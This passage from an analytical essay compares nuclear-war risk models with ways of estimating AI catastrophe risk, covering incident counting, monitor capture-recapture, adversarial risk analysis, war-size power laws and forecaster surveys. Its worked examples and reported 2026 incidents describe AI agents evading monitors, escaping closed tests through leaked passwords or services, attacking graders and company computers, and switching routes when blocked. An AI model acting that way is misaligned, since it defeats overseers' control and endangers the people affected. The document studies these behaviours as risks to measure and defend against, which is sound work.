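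Multiplying averages like this can also give the wrong answer even if each average is right, because an agent that is good at breaking into computers is probably also good at hiding and hard to stop. Suppose half of the harmful agents are skilled, with a 0.2% chance of reaching critical systems and a 50% chance of evading people. The other half have no chance of reaching those systems and a 6% chance of evading people. The averages are still 0.1% and 28%, but the rate becomes 10 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one catastrophe in 200 years. Barrett handled a similar problem by giving crises their own branch of the nuclear tree, and an analyst could do the same for skilled agents if someone could measure how common they are.

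### Incidents as precursors

The best data for nuclear models come from *precursors*, such as false alarms and near misses. NORAD's false alarms are useful because the same kinds of satellites and radars produced them for years and officers recorded them. The AI incidents of 2026 could similarly help estimate *a*, the number of times a year that an agent starts on a harmful course.

However, an incident rate applies to a particular model, task and set of safeguards. The July attack is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it is little help in estimating how often next year's products will misbehave, because most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI has since locked away.

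AI incidents can also be harder to count than nuclear false alarms, because an agent may hide what it does. If a company records 20 incidents one year and five the next, its agents may have misbehaved less often, or its monitors may have caught a smaller share of the misbehaviour. To find out which, the company could plant examples of known misbehaviour and check how many the monitors catch.

The company could also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two monitors, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the first monitor catches 20 incidents and the second catches 10 of those, the second probably catches about half of all incidents. If the second catches 15 in total, there were probably about 30, including five that both missed. This works only if the monitors are independent. Two copies of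 one model would tend to miss the same incidents, so the company would underestimate the total.

Precursors also provide little evidence about the later steps. Nuclear modellers had hundreds of alarms but at most one case of leaders deciding how to respond to a serious one. Similarly, thousands of minor AI incidents would not be enough to estimate the chance that people would fail to stop a much more capable agent.

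### A hazard that reacts to the defences

Even a complete list of incidents could mislead if the agents change their behaviour when people improve the defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, made this argument against the US Department of Homeland Security's use of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors. The department multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by its consequences.

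A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may choose a target based on which buildings people have reinforced. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking itself reduces the probability of the top two attacks to zero.

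Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect the attacker to choose B, and so would protect only against B.

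But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work. If so, he uses B 60% of the time and switches to A the other 40%. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The defender estimated the chances of success correctly but didn't account for what the attacker could learn.

Past success rates can also mislead when more skilled attackers are used mainly for one type of attack. In invented data from Brown and Cox, 46% of type A attacks and 11% of type B attacks succeeded, but the terrorists had used their elite members almost entirely for A. Among both elite and ordinary members, B succeeded about twice as often as A. Strengthening the defences against A would push attackers towards B and make more of their attacks succeed. AI incident statistics could mislead in the same way if developers give their most capable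 models different tasks from their weaker ones.

Closing one of two escape routes may not halve the risk from AI agents. Suppose 100 agents try to get out of a closed test. Fifty go through a software service and 50 use leaked passwords, and a fifth of each group succeeds, so 20 get out. A fault tree with fixed probabilities predicts that closing the software service will reduce this to ten. But if all 50 blocked agents switch to passwords, 20 still get out. If 30 switch and 20 give up, 16 get out. The risk falls by half only if no agent switches, and records from before the closure can't show how many will. Mythos 5 searched for another email provider after its first attempts failed, which suggests that some agents would switch.

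### Modelling the opponent's choices

*Adversarial risk analysis* replaces the fixed probability of an attack with a model of how the opponent chooses. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, presented it as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes and reasons perfectly. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that real opponents conceal their beliefs and are often less ruthless and calculating than this. In their version, the defender's analyst works through four steps:

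1. List what the opponent might want, believe and be able to do, and give each possibility a probability.
2. Work out what each possible opponent would do.
3. Add up the results to get a probability for each attack.
4. Choose the defence with the best expected outcome.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that an agent is pursuing a high test score and a 40% chance that it is pursuing computing power. An agent pursuing the score values breaking into the grader at 10, breaking into the company's main computers at 6 and stopping at 2. An agent pursuing computing power values breaking into the main computers at 8 and the other two options at 0. The developer should therefore put the probability of an attack at 60% for the grader and 40% for the main computers.

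If the developer secures the grader perfectly, the agent pursuing the score attacks the main computers instead, which makes an attack on them certain. If the developer also raises the value of stopping to 7, that agent stops, and the probability of an attack on the main computers falls back to 40%. A fault tree with fixed probabilities would not show this benefit, because rewarding an agent for stopping doesn't block any route.

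The first step is the weak point because, as Banks and colleagues acknowledge, the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest input to obtain. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox argue that asking analysts to guess what terrorists know may be worse than useless if the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They propose that the defender consider every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence and choose the defence with the least bad worst case. They also recommend spending on infrastructure that recovers quickly, which helps no matter what the attacker chooses.

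Analysts can infer a terrorist group's aims from its demands and from what they know about human motives, but a developer may not know which aims to list for an AI agent. If no developer has thought of a particular misaligned goal, the analysis gives it a probability of zero and misses any attack that only this goal would lead to. Banks and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about an opponent's aims from uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. Both are severe with AI agents, since a model may be pursuing a goal, copying other agents or playing a character.

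Unlike counter-terrorism analysts, AI developers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, block one route and count how often it tries another. They can therefore measure what the model does without knowing its aim. These counts would give better probabilities than expert guesses, as long as the model doesn't recognise the test and the testers have thought of the routes that matter.

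### How deadly wars get

In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a *power law*, meaning that the chance of a war falls by a constant factor each time its size is multiplied by ten. Clauset tested this claim on his 95 wars, fought between 1823 and 2003, which killed from 1,000 soldiers to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found that the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x to the power of −1.53, with an uncertainty of 0.07 in the exponent.

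The chance that a war kills more than x soldiers then falls as x to the power of −0.53, so about 30% of the wars that kill more than 10,000 soldiers kill more than 100,000, and about 30% of those kill more than a million. On these figures, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in a given century is 43%.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers a broader set of 565 conflicts since AD 1, each of which killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. It reports a shape parameter of about 1.5. This measures something different from Clauset's 1.53, so his 0.53 should be compared with its inverse, about 0.67. On Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, about 22% of very large conflicts grow at least ten times larger, compared with 30% on Clauset's. The two results are fairly close, considering that Clauset's covers soldiers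 killed in wars between states and Cirillo and Taleb's covers all deaths in many kinds of conflict.

An exponent below 1 implies that the average war kills infinitely many people, but no war can kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper limit. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the average in the historical record is 17.7 million deaths, but they estimate the true average at 36.9 million. The historical average is too low because the worst wars are so rare that even 2,000 years may not include one.

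They also calculate that wars with more than five million deaths have come 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that the world has become safer. Neither dataset contains a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so applying these exponents to nuclear war is already an extrapolation, and applying them to AI is a bigger one.

The estimated chance of the worst disasters depends heavily on the exponent. If a disaster kills more than a million people, the chance that it kills more than a billion is one in 39 with an exponent of 0.53 and about one in 32,000 with an exponent of 1.5. These figures ignore the limit set by the world's population. Nobody can estimate the exponent for AI disasters from the incidents of 2026, because none of them is known to have killed anyone.

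### What makes a disaster grow

Without data on AI disasters, the best guide to their distribution may be the process that makes some wars so much larger than others. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that a war can be large because it starts large, lasts a long time or escalates. They compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. When they simulated wars with realistic durations and first-year deaths but no escalation, they got too few large wars between states. Adding random year-to-year increases and decreases in deaths made the simulated sizes match the historical ones.

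Clauset and colleagues estimate that each further year of a war brings a 10% chance that annual deaths will roughly double and a 1% chance that they will grow at least tenfold. Civil wars tend to subside once they become very large, but wars between states are as likely to escalate as to subside, however large they already are. The researchers suggest that this is because rebels run short of people and resources, whereas governments can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. The evidence for wars between states is thinner, because it comes from only 97 year-to-year changes.

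The size of a war depends heavily on repeated decisions to escalate, continue or surrender. A nuclear war could escalate much faster than other wars, but leaders could still stop before using every weapon, and their arsenals are finite.

Some of these limits might not apply to an AI system. It would have no soldiers to grow tired and no population demanding peace, and nobody knows whether it could surrender permanently. A system that could copy itself onto stolen computers would not be limited to a fixed arsenal. If a widely used model had a fault that made it act harmfully under certain conditions, many copies could cause harm at once, and the disaster would start large without having to escalate. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not affect people in Australia, but a modern conflict could spread everywhere. Computer networks connect the potential victims of an AI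 disaster even more closely. These are reasons to expect AI disasters to have a fatter tail than wars.

There are also reasons to expect a thinner tail for AI incidents than for wars, with a smaller share of them growing into catastrophes. Wars escalate partly because each side answers the other's attacks, but during an AI incident nearly everyone involved may want it to stop, including the agent's owners. An agent that runs on someone else's computers can't escalate once the computers' owner shuts it down. If its goal is a test score or more computing power, it would also gain little from mass deaths, and it might lose the workers who keep its electricity running. An early incident could lead to better safeguards before a larger one happens.

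The reasons for a thinner tail apply best to current agents, which depend on people and whose owners can stop them, and those for a fatter tail apply to systems that could keep running without their owners' cooperation. If AI companies eventually build such systems, the distribution of harm could change within a few years, and data collected before the change would understate the worst cases.

The pattern of wars has been stable since 1823. In a paper quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), Clauset argues that individuals shape particular wars but have a limited effect on the long-term pattern because the international system is distributed. AI development is much more concentrated, so one company's decisions could have a larger effect on the overall distribution of AI catastrophes.

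### Asking forecasters

Another way to compare the two risks is to ask the same people about both. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about nuclear war, AI, pathogens and other dangers. Some were subject experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked about human extinction separately. Using one definition for every cause makes the forecasts easier to compare than the estimates from published nuclear models.

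The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports a median estimate of 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters for extinction caused by AI. The experts seem to have considered AI about as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war, pathogens and everything else combined. This comparison is rough because medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

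The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. The forecasters discussed the questions in teams and competed for prizes, but in most categories the groups' estimates did not converge. After the groups had heard each other's arguments, their final estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by more than a factor of seven.

Superforecasters' good record on short-term questions is a stronger reason to trust their estimates of nuclear risk than their estimates of AI risk. They have succeeded mostly on political and economic questions, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or to events decades away. AI experts know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to cause a disaster may be more likely to become experts on it.

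The tournament included a near-term nuclear question, whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. The first date passed without such an attack, but that is only weak evidence about whether a forecast of 2% was better than one of 0.5%.

The dispute over AI will be even harder to settle. The forecasters most worried about AI made especially extreme predictions for the distant future, but not for the next few years. If both camps expected similar things in the near term, near-term events can't show which camp is right about the rest of the century.

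The AI forecasts have probably also become outdated faster than the nuclear ones. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost four years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI forecasters had to imagine most of the systems they were judging, whereas nuclear weapons had existed for decades.
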